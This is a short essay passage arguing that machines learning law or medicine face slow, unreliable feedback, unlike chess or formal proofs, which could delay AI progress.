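Knowledge missing from the text could still cause long delays. A machine can check millions of chess games or formal proofs, but as Narayanan notes, it can't write millions of legal arguments and learn immediately which ones were good. Medical knowledge has gaps that only new experiments can fill. In such fields a machine would have to learn from slow, unreliable feedback, which is much closer to evolution's situation.
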